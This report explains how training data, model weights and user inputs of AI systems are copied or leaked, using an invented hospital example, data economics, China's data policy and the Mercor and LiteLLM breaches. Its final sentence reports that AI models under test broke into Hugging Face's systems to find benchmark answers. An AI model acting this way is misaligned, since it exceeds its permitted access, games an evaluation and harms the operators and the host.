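# Data Security in AI Systems: How Training Data, Model Weights and User Inputs Are Copied or Leaked

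## What an AI system holds that can be copied

Data security means preventing people from reading, changing or destroying data without permission. An AI system holds three kinds of data that someone might want to copy: the examples its developers used to train it, the weights (the numbers the model learned from those examples), and whatever users submit to it. A thief can take any of these by breaking into a computer that stores them. Some training data can also leak through the system's answers, which cannot happen with ordinary file storage. Attackers may also tamper with data to make a model misbehave, but that problem has its own defences, and this report covers only copying and leakage.

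*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, uses a finer division of seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures (the layout of a model's calculation), weights, and two kinds of connecting software that carry data in and out. It includes user inputs only as traffic through the connecting software, which is a reason to prefer the coarser division when the aim is to protect users too.

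In an invented example, a hospital group holds one million clinical notes, the free-text records that doctors and nurses write about patients. It downloads an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters (roughly another word for weights). "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the weights for anyone to use. The group trains the model further on its notes and sells access to other hospitals, whose staff use it to draft discharge letters and ask questions about their own patients.

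### One clinical note, from the ward to the model and back

In one of the million notes, for example, a doctor has written 400 words about a 58-year-old woman with chest pain, including her name, date of birth, medication and a remark about her drinking. The note is first stored in the hospital's record system, where ward staff can open it.

The group's engineers export the woman's note, with all the others, into a training set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers and data workers collect, clean and standardise raw data at this stage until a model can learn from it. Much of this work is manual, especially labelling. For each note, somebody has to supply the answer the model should learn to give, here a good discharge letter. The hospital group hires an outside company for this, so the woman's note is now also on a contractor's machines. The engineers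 hold some notes back as testing data, to see how the model does on cases that were not in its training data. Sherman points out that an organisation may save its most sensitive and realistic examples for testing, so test sets deserve as much care as training sets, and perhaps more.

Before training, software splits the note into tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. The numbers look meaningless to a person, but they don't hide the note, because anyone with the model's vocabulary list (public for an open-weight model) can turn them back into English.

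A language model is a very long calculation that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next in the note, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The developer of the original model did this with an enormous amount of general text. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The hospital group avoids that expense by only fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The fine-tuned model has the same 70 billion weights, with slightly different values.

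At two bytes each, a common format, the weights take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The million notes, at 400 words each, take up less than 3 gigabytes as plain text. Anyone can download the original model, so it doesn't need protecting, but the group has to guard its own version, whose weights were changed by training on the notes. No entry in the weights file corresponds to the note about the woman with chest pain. The note's effect is spread across many weights and mixed with the effects of all the others, but the model may still have memorized parts of it, meaning that it gives those exact passages unusually high probability.

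The group now builds a system around the model. Most of the places where data can leak are in the system rather than the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The hospital group's system has a login, a filter for harmful requests and an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed way for one program to send a request to another and get a reply. A customer hospital's software sends a prompt through the API, the group's server runs the model on it, and text comes back. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. The customer never receives the weights, but one who collects enough answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation.

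The system starts to receive new clinical notes with the first prompt. A doctor at a customer hospital might paste in the record of a patient the group has never treated and ask for a summary. If the group offers retrieval, she doesn't need to paste anything, because software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to her question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use facts that were never in its training data. The group may also sell an agent, which is a model with tools such as a web browser, a calendar or an email account that works through a task in several steps with much less human supervision. An agent that can both open a record and send a message can send that record outside the hospital.

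The server also logs which account sent which prompt, when, and what the model answered. Engineers want these logs for billing and for tracing faults. The man's record is now in the group's logs, controlled by an organisation that has never treated him. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter from a European training course, says that many providers keep such data to improve their models or for diagnostics. It advises customers to read the contract closely or to run a model on their own machines.

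If the group then adds the exchanges that doctors rated highly to next year's fine-tuning data, the man's record becomes training data and passes into the weights. European data protection law requires a suitable legal basis when an organisation uses personal data for a new purpose, as the same chapter explains, and this applies to the group's own notes as much as to its customers' prompts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, sets the same security standard for user feedback that enters a model as for training data. It also recommends that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, so a summary of a confidential record would also be confidential.

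By this point the group has a lot to protect, and different people can access different parts of it in their normal work.

| Asset (invented example) | Who can reach it in normal operation |
|---|---|
| Original clinical notes | Ward staff; administrators of the record system |
| Training and test sets, with labels | The group's engineers; the labelling company; the cloud provider that stores them |
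| Fine-tuned weights | The group's engineers; the cloud provider that runs the servers |
| The model's answers | Every account holder at every customer hospital |
| Prompts and uploaded files | The customer's staff who sent them; the group's operators; the cloud provider |
| Documents open to retrieval | The customer's staff; the retrieval software, acting for whoever asks a question |
| Logs | The group's engineers and support staff; whoever prepares the next training set |
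| Passwords, API keys and encryption keys | Administrators; each customer's software, for its own key |

### The conventional model of data security

Security specialists had methods for guarding such assets long before language models. LibreTexts' *FISMA*, a textbook page on the US federal statute, quotes the law's three aims. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity means guarding against improper changes or destruction, and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Copying and leakage are failures of confidentiality. They can happen without affecting integrity or availability because data is nonrival, meaning that many parties can use it at once, and a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

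Organisations can protect confidentiality with a well-tried set of tools. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a working example built from commercial products. It begins with an inventory, in which one product searches the organisation's network for sensitive files and tags them so that none are left unprotected because they were forgotten. Access control then determines which people and programs may open which files, and multi-factor authentication requires users to provide more than a password to log in. Logging records what normal activity looks like, so that abnormal activity stands out.

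Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so losing a laptop need not expose the data on it. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend the AES-256 standard for both. Neither kind helps much against an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account, because the system decrypts files for the intruder as it would for the engineer. Data also has to be readable somewhere while a program works on it. For this reason, both guides add a third state, data in use or in processing, and it is the hardest of the three to protect.

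An organisation can delete data it no longer needs, but pressing "delete" often leaves the contents on the disk. The agencies therefore advise wiping drives before reusing or discarding them, either by overwriting the data or by destroying its decryption key.

Some of the damage from a breach can be reversed. In *Data Confidentiality* (2024), the same team's companion volume on detection and recovery, administrators revoke compromised passwords and issue new encryption keys so that the stolen ones no longer work. An organisation can also restore a corrupted file from a backup, but the team acknowledges that no method is guaranteed to recover every copy of a leaked file. The hospital group can replace a customer's API key in a minute, but it cannot replace the medical history of the woman with chest pain once that has leaked.

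In Sherman's view, this toolkit protects much of an AI system. He finds that many risks to AI data are risks to data of any kind, and that access controls, monitoring and encryption would mitigate them. He is surely right about most rows of the table above. A training set on a badly configured server, for example, is exposed just as any other database would be. NIST takes a similar approach in its own AI project. NIST (2026), a draft outline of extra controls for predictive AI, is written for organisations that already have a standard set of conventional controls. It adjusts or adds to them, with measures such as blocking exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system) and filtering the model's output. The controls are still under development, according to the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The page has had this name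 since October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Sherman does identify two risks that existing practice handles badly, but both are forms of tampering. NIST (2025), a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, gives a better list of exceptions for leakage. An attacker with access to a trained model may be able to reconstruct records from the training data, work out whether a particular person's record was in it, or recover information about the model itself by sending queries. Conventional security tools don't stop these attacks because the tools rely on three assumptions about data, none of which holds for a trained model.

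Conventional data security assumes that data sits in known places. If a hospital trains a model on patients' notes, an inventory tool will find the training set and the weights file. But searching the weights file for a patient's name will return nothing, whether or not the model can recite her note. If she asks the hospital to delete her record, staff can remove it from the database, the training set and eventually the backups, but doing so won't change the weights.

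Conventional security also assumes that an administrator can grant or refuse access record by record. In the hospital's record system, a cardiology nurse may not be allowed to open psychiatric notes. The model has one set of weights for everybody, shaped by all one million notes, and nobody can switch off the influence of the psychiatric notes for that nurse alone. The usual definition of a breach is also hard to apply. Fisher and colleagues treat access as a breach only when the person or system is unauthorised, and the threats they designed for are malicious outsiders, malicious insiders, ransomware, misaddressed emails and misplaced hardware. A customer who questions the model until it produces a patient's history does not fit easily into any of these categories, because the account is valid and the log records a customer using the product.

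The last assumption is that a copy looks like the original. It is rarely written down, but monitoring depends on it. The detection tools in the NIST design monitor for people moving sensitive files by USB stick, printer or email, so they must be able to recognise those files. But a model can reveal the woman's diagnosis, her medication and the remark about her drinking in sentences that her doctor never wrote. A competitor who has distilled the group's model has a file of weights that may not have a single number in common with the group's file.

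## Why the threat model changes when data is a factor of production

Before choosing defences, an organisation needs a threat model, a statement of what it is protecting, from whom, how someone could take it, and how much harm the loss would do. A hospital that keeps clinical notes only to treat its patients has a fairly simple threat model. The notes are secret, the danger comes from intruders and careless staff, and the fewer people who can open them the better. The hospital group in the invented example has a harder problem because it also uses the notes as a factor of production, an input to making goods and services, like land, labour or capital. It now earns money when other people benefit from the notes, and most ways of letting them benefit also give somebody a chance to make a copy.

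### Why data is worth sharing, and why firms hoard it

An hour of an accountant's time can serve only one firm, but because data is nonrival, any number of firms can train on the same million images at once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, compare this to an imaginary economy in which every car worker could use the whole industry's machinery at the same time. Their simplest model of a firm is

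Y = D^η × L

where Y is the firm's output, L is its labour, D is the data it can use, and η (eta) measures how much data matters. If the firm doubles its workforce and keeps the same data, output doubles, because the new workers use the data that the old ones were already using. Had D been machinery, the firm would have needed a second set. If it doubles its data as well, output more than doubles: with η at 0.1, an invented value, it grows by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Economists call this increasing returns.

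In the model, each unit that a firm sells generates one unit of data, much as each mile driven by a self-driving car does. The data that a firm can use is then

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here x is the share of its own data that a firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, N is the number of firms, and α is the weight of the firm's own data relative to other firms' data. If there are ten equal firms, α is one half, and each firm uses all its own data, the bracket equals 0.5 without sharing and 5.5 with complete sharing. At η = 0.1, this elevenfold increase lets each firm produce about 30% more with the same staff.

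Real gains may be much smaller, and they depend on which data a firm adds. Jones and Tonetti cite research on Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with more weeks of data on a product but not much with more products in the same category.

A firm may refuse to sell its data even when sharing it would be better overall, because the buyer might use the data to build something that replaces the seller's product, and the licence fee may not make up for that loss. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. A program trained on images from every patient in the country would probably work better than one trained on a single hospital network's patients, but no single hospital gains enough from selling its images for the larger collection to be assembled. In their model, firms that own data may also use too much of it themselves, with too little regard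 for their customers' privacy.

Their preferred remedy is to give consumers the property rights to their data, so that they can weigh privacy against payment and sell to every interested buyer. In their numerical examples, this often comes close to the best possible outcome. But the model leaves out some harms, such as an insurer turning away people with high health risks, which is a serious omission for clinical notes.

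A firm can only hoard data that is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Jones and Tonetti suggest that data may be easier to keep exclusive than ideas are, because a firm can encrypt and monitor data, while engineers change jobs and take their ideas with them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data only partially excludable, since a holder can restrict access but copies are easy to make. Both descriptions seem right, at different times. Good security can keep a dataset exclusive until the first sale, and after that its exclusivity depends on how the buyer behaves. Jones and Tonetti class a trained algorithm as an idea, but the hospital group's trained algorithm is a 140-gigabyte file, which is far easier to move than an engineer's know-how.

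The value of data also depends on what a buyer already has. A company with ten million similar notes might pay very little for the group's, while one that has heart scans of the same patients but no written diagnoses might pay a lot. Combining data also raises the risk, since a note without a name may identify nobody until someone matches it with a list of appointment times. So the group can't judge how valuable or dangerous its notes are from the notes alone.

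Selling data also involves what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it makes copying possible, and a buyer who has seen the whole dataset may no longer need to pay for it. If the seller refuses inspection, buyers can't tell good data from bad, so they won't pay the price of good data. Inspection also doesn't show whether the seller had the right to sell. For example, a buyer can't tell from a clinical note whether the patient consented. Sellers can instead offer a sample, work through a broker, or let the buyer run tests without receiving the data.

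### What buyers have paid

Threat models need an estimate of what a loss would cost, and market prices are one place to start. The table lists some of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected from announcements, company filings and press reports.

| Data | Seller and buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News archive | News Corp to OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
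| Social media posts | Reddit to Google | About $60 million a year |
| Anonymised patient and genomic data | Tempus, to buyers in health AI | $200 million over three years |
| Scientific publications | Wiley to several AI companies | $23 million |
| Non-fiction books | HarperCollins to Microsoft | $5,000 per title, half of it to the author |
| Stock images | Freepik to unnamed AI firms | 2 to 4 cents per image |
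| Unpublished video | Creators to OpenAI and Meta | $1 to $4 per minute |

These figures show only the order of magnitude. Most data deals are private, so the list covers only those that someone chose to disclose or had to. Both authors work for Open Data Labs, a data company, so they have an interest in data being seen as a valuable asset. Their list also includes transactions that aren't ordinary data sales, such as a $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They report that exclusivity raises the price and point to the News Corp deal, but one deal isn't enough to separate the premium for exclusivity from the price of a very large archive.

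In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, in a settlement over books copied without permission. The settlement also required Anthropic to delete the data. Microsoft paid HarperCollins more per title, though the books and the rights differed.

The people who made the data, or whom it describes, seldom get any of the money from its sale. By Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's count, only intermediaries received money in 17 of the 24 deals. Sellers can therefore earn a lot from data that would mostly hurt other people if it were exposed.

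### China's attempt to build a market in data

China's government has made this economic view national policy. In 2020 it named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff report for the US Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In December 2022, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the central document, a set of policy guidelines known as the Opinions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2023).

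In *构建数据基础制度 更好发挥数据要素作用* (Pan, 2022), an interview for the state news agency Xinhua, an official of the planning agency that led the drafting said that existing rules on property and trade fit data badly because it is intangible, use doesn't consume it, and anyone can copy it without limit at almost no cost. The drafters therefore played down ownership and concentrated on use. They set out separate rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products, instead of a single owner's right.

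Those rights were rather vague until July 2026, when the National Data Administration's *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026) set out trial rules for registering them. The right to hold covers keeping lawfully obtained data, or having someone else keep it. The right to use covers processing, combining and analysing data to improve a business or create derived data. The right to operate covers supplying data to others, for example by selling it, licensing it or pledging it as security for a loan. The hospital group might have all three rights over its notes, while a company that licensed the notes could use them but not pass them on. But the rights are separate only in law, because anyone who receives a readable copy is physically able to keep it, use it and pass it on.

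An April 2026 draft of the registration rules also allowed for nonrivalry by letting several parties have the same right to the same data at once (translated in China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)*, 2026). If partners merged their data without a clear agreement about the result, each could hold and use the merged data but would need the others' consent to register the right to supply it to outsiders.

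The Opinions are stricter about public data, which includes data that public institutions generate while providing services. They say institutions should offer this data as models, verification services and other products, without releasing the raw data. CSET's English translation mistakenly says that "raw data does leave the domain", but the Chinese original, printed in Hunan Daily (2022), is 原始数据不出域, which means that raw data does *not* leave the provider's domain. The same sentence says that data should be "available but not visible", a phrase for techniques that let others compute on data without seeing it. For trade in raw data more generally, the Opinions only advise prudence.

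Seventeen agencies followed this with a plan to get data into wider use, which CSET has also translated as *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2026). The plan covers 2024 to 2026 and starts from increasing returns to scale and low-cost reuse, much as Jones and Tonetti do. The agencies aimed to create more than 300 exemplary applications and double the volume of data trading by the end of 2026, while maintaining security throughout.

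The Chinese government set out the security details in January 2025 in *关于完善数据流通安全治理 更好促进数据要素市场化价值化的实施方案*, a plan for keeping data secure as it circulates. Under the plan, a provider must make sure that its data comes from a lawful source, and a recipient must not use the data beyond the agreed scope. The government encourages the two sides to divide their responsibilities by contract. It also wants to explore audits and tracing, with digital watermarks and data fingerprints (marks or patterns that identify a particular copy) as evidence of who was responsible for a leak, and it plans to study insurance for data security. For "important data", a legal category with special protection, it encourages keeping the raw data where it is. The government hopes to have most of this system in place by the end of 2027.

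Chinese firms have behaved much as Jones and Tonetti's model would predict. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff found that private technology companies were reluctant to share data they saw as a competitive advantage, and that most data trading still happened through direct agreements between two parties. Official exchanges handled or registered about 20% of transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021. The staff write for a legislature that regards China as a rival, but they describe both progress and failures.

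Valuing data has been even harder than getting firms to trade it. China's accounting rules let companies record data as an asset, initially at what it cost to produce, which may be far from what it can earn. In June 2026 regulators stopped approving new securities backed by data assets, partly over doubts about underwriting standards. The commission's staff also cite people in the industry who said the underlying data was unlikely to bring in much cash.

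Data registration has been popular. Zhejiang province alone had issued more than 31,000 certificates under its own earlier scheme by April 2026, according to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026). A certificate can help show who has a right to data, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the data.

### What changes in the threat model

A data thief leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A warehouse manager can find a theft by counting the stock, but the hospital group would still have all of its million notes after a theft. It has to catch the copying as it happens or find the copy somewhere else, and until then it can't tell whether its notes have been stolen. Copying takes nothing from the owner, with the partial exception of test data. If the group's test notes end up in another company's training data, the group still has the file but can no longer use it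 to test that company's model fairly.

Trading data also increases the number of people who could copy it. A hospital that only treats patients can try to keep outsiders away from its notes, but if it licenses them, each buyer, reseller and research partner has a valid reason to download them. Checking permissions doesn't help much, because these recipients have permission. The hospital needs to know what a recipient will do with the notes, who else will get them, and whether the recipient competes with it. It should also ask what happens if the recipient fails. The Opinions call for rights and obligations to move together when a company that processes data merges, splits up or goes bankrupt, so a copy could end up with an organisation that the hospital never chose.

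A product made from data can contain some of that data. This is a weakness in the Chinese approach to public data, because the Opinions offer models as a way to share the benefit without moving the raw data. Sharing a model that has memorized part of a note can also share that part, even though the original file never moves. Under the April draft, a company could register rights in derived data if it had substantially changed the content, form and structure and greatly increased the value. Model weights look nothing like a clinical note, so they might well pass this test, but the model could still reveal the woman's medication. The group should therefore list its models, summaries and statistics as possible ways for the notes to leak.

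When data is traded, copying it can reduce its market value even if it was never secret. Google and OpenAI paid for Reddit's posts and News Corp's articles, which were already available to readers. A security team that protects data according to its secrecy might give such an archive almost no protection, even though bulk copying could cost the owner a large contract. Conversely, if a neighbour reads a remark about a woman's drinking in one of a million notes, she loses her privacy, but the market value of the notes hardly changes. A threat model for traded data needs to record both kinds of loss, because they can call for different defences.

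Owners also can't recall a copy. A court can order a known company to delete what it took, as the settlement with Anthropic required, but it's very hard to show that no other copy exists, and an unknown copier will never receive the order. Afterwards, the owner can usually hope for compensation at best, so it's more important to decide beforehand how much data to let out. If the group can sell access to a regularly updated feed, a stolen copy will go out of date, which partly protects the group's income but doesn't protect the patients.

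Refusing every request is sensible for an archive that nobody needs, but when data is a factor of production, refusing means giving up whatever the data would have helped to make. *数据安全面面观*, the opening chapter of a data security textbook from Tsinghua University Press, describes a double bind in which organisations that fear leaks won't share data, while disorderly sharing exposes trade secrets and personal information. Security staff get the blame for a leak but rarely for a useful project that never happened, so the threat model needs to list what is lost by refusing as a separate item.

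### What a leak would cost the hospital group

In a simplified version of the invented example, a model trained on the notes saves the group's own hospitals $2 million a year. Three software companies each pay $1 million a year for a licence to train on a copy of the notes with the names removed. These figures exclude what customer hospitals pay to use the model.

| What happens (invented figures, $ million a year) | Own use | Licences | Total |
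|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary licences, no leak | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One licensee secretly gives its copy to a fourth company | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The notes become public and all three licensees stop paying | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The group never licenses the notes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One exclusive licence, no leak | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A rival of the exclusive licensee gets a copy, and the price falls to that of an ordinary licence | 2 | 1 | 3 |

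None of the leaks in the table reduces the value of the group's own use, because its doctors can keep using the model no matter who else has the notes. That would change if a competitor used the notes to take away customers. The secret copy in the second row doesn't appear in the accounts, although it may have cost the group a fourth sale worth up to $1 million a year. Under an exclusive licence, one extra copy does much more damage, $3 million a year, because the buyer was paying for exclusivity.

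The group would earn no licence income if the notes leaked publicly or if it never licensed them. Judged by income alone, locking the notes away could therefore look as bad as losing them, although the two outcomes would be very different for patients. Zero licence income is the worst case after a leak, since a careful company might keep paying for clear legal permission even if it could get an unlawful copy for free.

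The group can use these amounts to decide whether licensing is worth the risk. Suppose a public leak costs it $3 million in licence income in the first year, and new notes then recover half of the remaining loss each year. Over time, the lost income approaches $6 million. Investigation, compensation and fines add $20 million, bringing the cost of a leak to $26 million. If the notes would be perfectly safe without licensing, licensing pays only if it raises the yearly chance of a public leak by less than 3/26, or about 11.5%. On the same figures, a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance from 5% to 2% is worth up to $780,000 a year.

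The calculation leaves out any harm to patients that the group doesn't have to pay for. If that harm were $100 per note, it would add $100 million and lower the acceptable increase in risk to about 2.4%. A group that considers only its own finances will therefore accept too much risk and buy too little security. Jones and Tonetti similarly worry that firms that own data won't adequately respect privacy.

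### Is this really a different problem?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it has little to do with how data usually gets out. On this view, most incidents come from ordinary failures, such as a stolen password or a database left open to the internet, and the remedy is ordinary security applied well. Sherman warns against "AI exceptionalism", the habit of treating AI as if it were separate from the cloud services and networks it runs on. This habit may lead people to assume that every question about AI data is new and to overlook decades of established practice.

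The sceptic can add that nonrival goods are not new. Film studios and software companies have long sold products that their customers could copy, and firms shared trade secrets with suppliers well before language models existed. All six changes fit into an ordinary threat model, with more names under "from whom" and more amounts under "cost". Concentrating on unusual attacks could even make the group less safe. An intruder with an engineer's password could copy all the notes in a single file of less than 3 gigabytes, while a customer would have to extract them from the model passage by passage.

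The textbook argues instead that data security used to mean keeping files sealed and unaltered, but now has to protect data throughout its life, as people process, exchange and use it. This view came out of a large data project where, the textbook reports, the team's existing security solutions had stopped working. But part of its account supports the sceptic. The team introduced strict identity checks for people using business applications, which largely stopped those applications from misusing data or collecting it in bulk. Leaks and mistakes during system maintenance remained a serious problem because the checks didn't cover that work. Both the gap and the control are conventional, and extending the checks to maintenance would go a long way towards closing the gap.

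The sceptic is right that the group should protect its logins, close any open databases and limit what its maintenance staff can reach before it spends money on anything more exotic. Counts of known incidents are weaker support for the rest of the sceptic's argument, because an open database is much easier to discover than a licensee who quietly keeps an extra copy. The lack of reports doesn't show that such copying is common either, so its frequency is hard to judge.

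Ordinary access control can't restrain a recipient whose access is legitimate. Sherman's advice to "know your supplier", which includes checking the security of customers and partners, partly fills that gap and is also established practice. It works best on careless partners. A dishonest one can pass the checks, sign the contract and still keep a copy, so the group has to decide which buyers need a copy of the notes at all.

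## Securing training data in storage and at suppliers

Like licensees, the hospital group's own engineers and contractors may hold copies of the notes that they don't need. They will have copied the notes many times before the group sells anything. At this stage the notes are still ordinary files, so conventional security tools work on them, provided somebody knows where all the files are.

### How one set of notes becomes thirteen

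A training pipeline is a series of programs that turn raw records into data a model can learn from. Each program usually reads one file and writes another, and engineers keep the earlier file in case they have to repeat a step. Training servers also store temporary copies, called caches, because fetching data over a network would leave expensive chips idle. Backup software then copies most of these files again.

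| Copy (invented example) | Location | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw export | Cloud storage | 1,000,000 |
| Cleaned text, with consistent dates and headings | Cloud storage | 1,000,000 |
| Copy for labelling | Labelling company | 1,000,000 |
| Labelled notes, divided into training and test sets | Cloud storage | 1,000,000 |
| Tokenised notes | Cloud storage | 1,000,000 |
| Caches on four training servers | Training servers | 4,000,000 |
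| Backups of the four files in cloud storage | Second data centre | 4,000,000 |
| Samples that five engineers took to check quality | Laptops | 50,000 |

That makes thirteen complete copies and five partial ones, not counting the original in the record system. Together they would take up less than 100 gigabytes, so the storage bill is too small to prompt anyone to delete them. They are also easier to read than the original, because the record system's access rules don't apply to exported files.

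### From inventory to deletion

The group should begin its inventory with the pipeline, by having each program register every file it writes. This is safer than using a tool that searches disks for patients' names, which will find the cleaned text but probably miss the tokenised file, because that file contains only numbers.

The same entry can hold the file's provenance, a record of where the data came from and what has happened to it since. The group would record the source file, the program that made the new file from it, the legal basis for using the notes, everyone who received a copy, and a deletion date. Staff can then look up which files contain the record of the woman with chest pain if she asks for it to be removed, or which files a supplier had if it reports a break-in.

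NSA, CISA and FBI recommend keeping provenance in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. When developers enlarge a dataset by making lasting changes to its items, such as cropping images, the agencies advise storing each result as a new entry. This helps to expose tampering, but it creates more copies. If the group made two reworded versions of every note to give the model more variety, it would have two million more notes to protect. The agencies accept that developers may need to delete older material. The group can avoid most of the conflict between deletion and an append-only ledger by putting only descriptions and hashes (short codes computed from files, which change if the files do) in the ledger and keeping the notes where staff can delete them.

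Next, the group classifies each file by the most sensitive data it contains. A cleaned, tokenised or sampled version keeps the classification of its source unless someone has confirmed that the sensitive parts are gone.

Minimising the data works best before export. A model that drafts discharge letters needs a patient's age but not her date of birth or address. The guidance recommends masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones. Masking is harder in free text, where a name can appear anywhere and a rare diagnosis may identify a patient even after their name is removed. The group can also send the labelling company fewer notes. If 50,000 labelled examples are enough, the company doesn't need the other 950,000. The model can still learn from those unlabelled notes by predicting the next token.

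Most access can go to programs instead of people. The cleaning program has to read the raw export and write the cleaned file, but no engineer needs permanent access to either. Each copy should have its own encryption key, so that a stolen key opens only one copy. Logs should record how much data each account reads as well as its logins, because reading a million notes is normal for a training program but needs an explanation if an engineer's account does it at three in the morning.

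After training, the group can keep the labelled notes and one backup, which leaves two complete copies instead of thirteen. It can rebuild the tokenised file if needed. Backups are awkward to edit, but destroying a copy's encryption key also makes every backup of that copy unreadable, unless somebody has saved a decrypted version. The drawback of deleting the other copies is that if the engineers find a mistake in the cleaning next year, they will have to export the notes again, and some records will have changed by then.

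### Which measures in the joint guidance prevent copying

The May 2025 guidance recommends ten practices but doesn't sort them by threat. Readers concerned about leaks have to do that themselves, because several of the practices do nothing to prevent data theft.

| Practice | Helps against copying | Helps against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Only by tracing copies | Yes |
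| Check files with hashes | No | Yes |
| Sign datasets and revisions digitally | No | Yes |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Classify data and control access | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypt data | Yes | Partly |
| Use certified storage devices | Yes | Partly |
| Mask data or use other privacy techniques | Yes | No |
| Delete data securely | Yes | No |
| Reassess risks regularly | Yes | Yes |

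Hashes and signatures reveal changes, and copying makes none, so stolen files will still pass every check.

The rest of the guidance is mostly about bad data: tampering, errors and drift, which is a gradual change in the inputs a system receives. This emphasis is justified because some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys the expired ones can change what developers download. For one such collection, this could cost as little as $60, according to the NSA (2025) and its partners. They also advise buyers to ask suppliers for certificates that a dataset contains no known compromised material. This protects a company from the data it receives, but the hospital group also needs promises about the data it sends out, and it will have to write those terms itself.

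### Labelling firms and expert-data vendors

A labelling company can take a copy of the notes, or its staff can log in to the group's system and work there. Logging in avoids creating another copy, and a 2026 breach at Mercor suggests that this can matter a good deal. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed the breach in the spring (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). After an investigation with outside experts, Mercor (2026) said the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

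Data can leak even under this arrangement if a vendor's monitoring software captures the screen while someone labels a clinical note. The vendor then has a copy of the note, even though the hospital never sent a file. In lawsuits covered by PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and that the breach exposed screenshots. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

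It is hard to tell how much data the attackers took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed as much as four terabytes. A complaint summarised on the law firm Hausfeld's page *Mercor Data Breach* alleges that they took about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. Both the gang and the plaintiffs benefit from a large figure. Mercor, which benefits from a small one, found that the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, but did not give a number.

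The breach also put training methods at risk. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Meta later ended the relationship, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. A vendor's instructions to its experts can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its model and how it grades the answers, so the hospital group should list its labelling instructions in the inventory along with the notes.

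### Shared software libraries

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. They had published two malicious versions that collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them. The versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with a security scanner in their release process.

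Pinning the library, a conventional control, would very probably have kept the poisoned versions out. Developers pin a library by naming the exact version their software will accept, so that a new release doesn't install itself. LiteLLM reported that users of its official packaged server were not affected because that package pins its libraries. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so somebody has to review and install updates on a schedule. Keys that expire quickly and work only from approved machines would have limited the damage after installation. Mercor has since started changing its credentials regularly, tightened its network controls and begun auditing outside software.

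FutureSearch, an outside company, was the first to report the problem to the public index that distributed the library, according to its own *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). An affected firm could have found the two version numbers in its installation logs, or noticed traffic to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else. Mercor's customers couldn't see Mercor's logs or traffic, so they had to wait for Mercor to tell them.

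### Dataset hosts

Many AI developers store public and private models and datasets with Hugging Face. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

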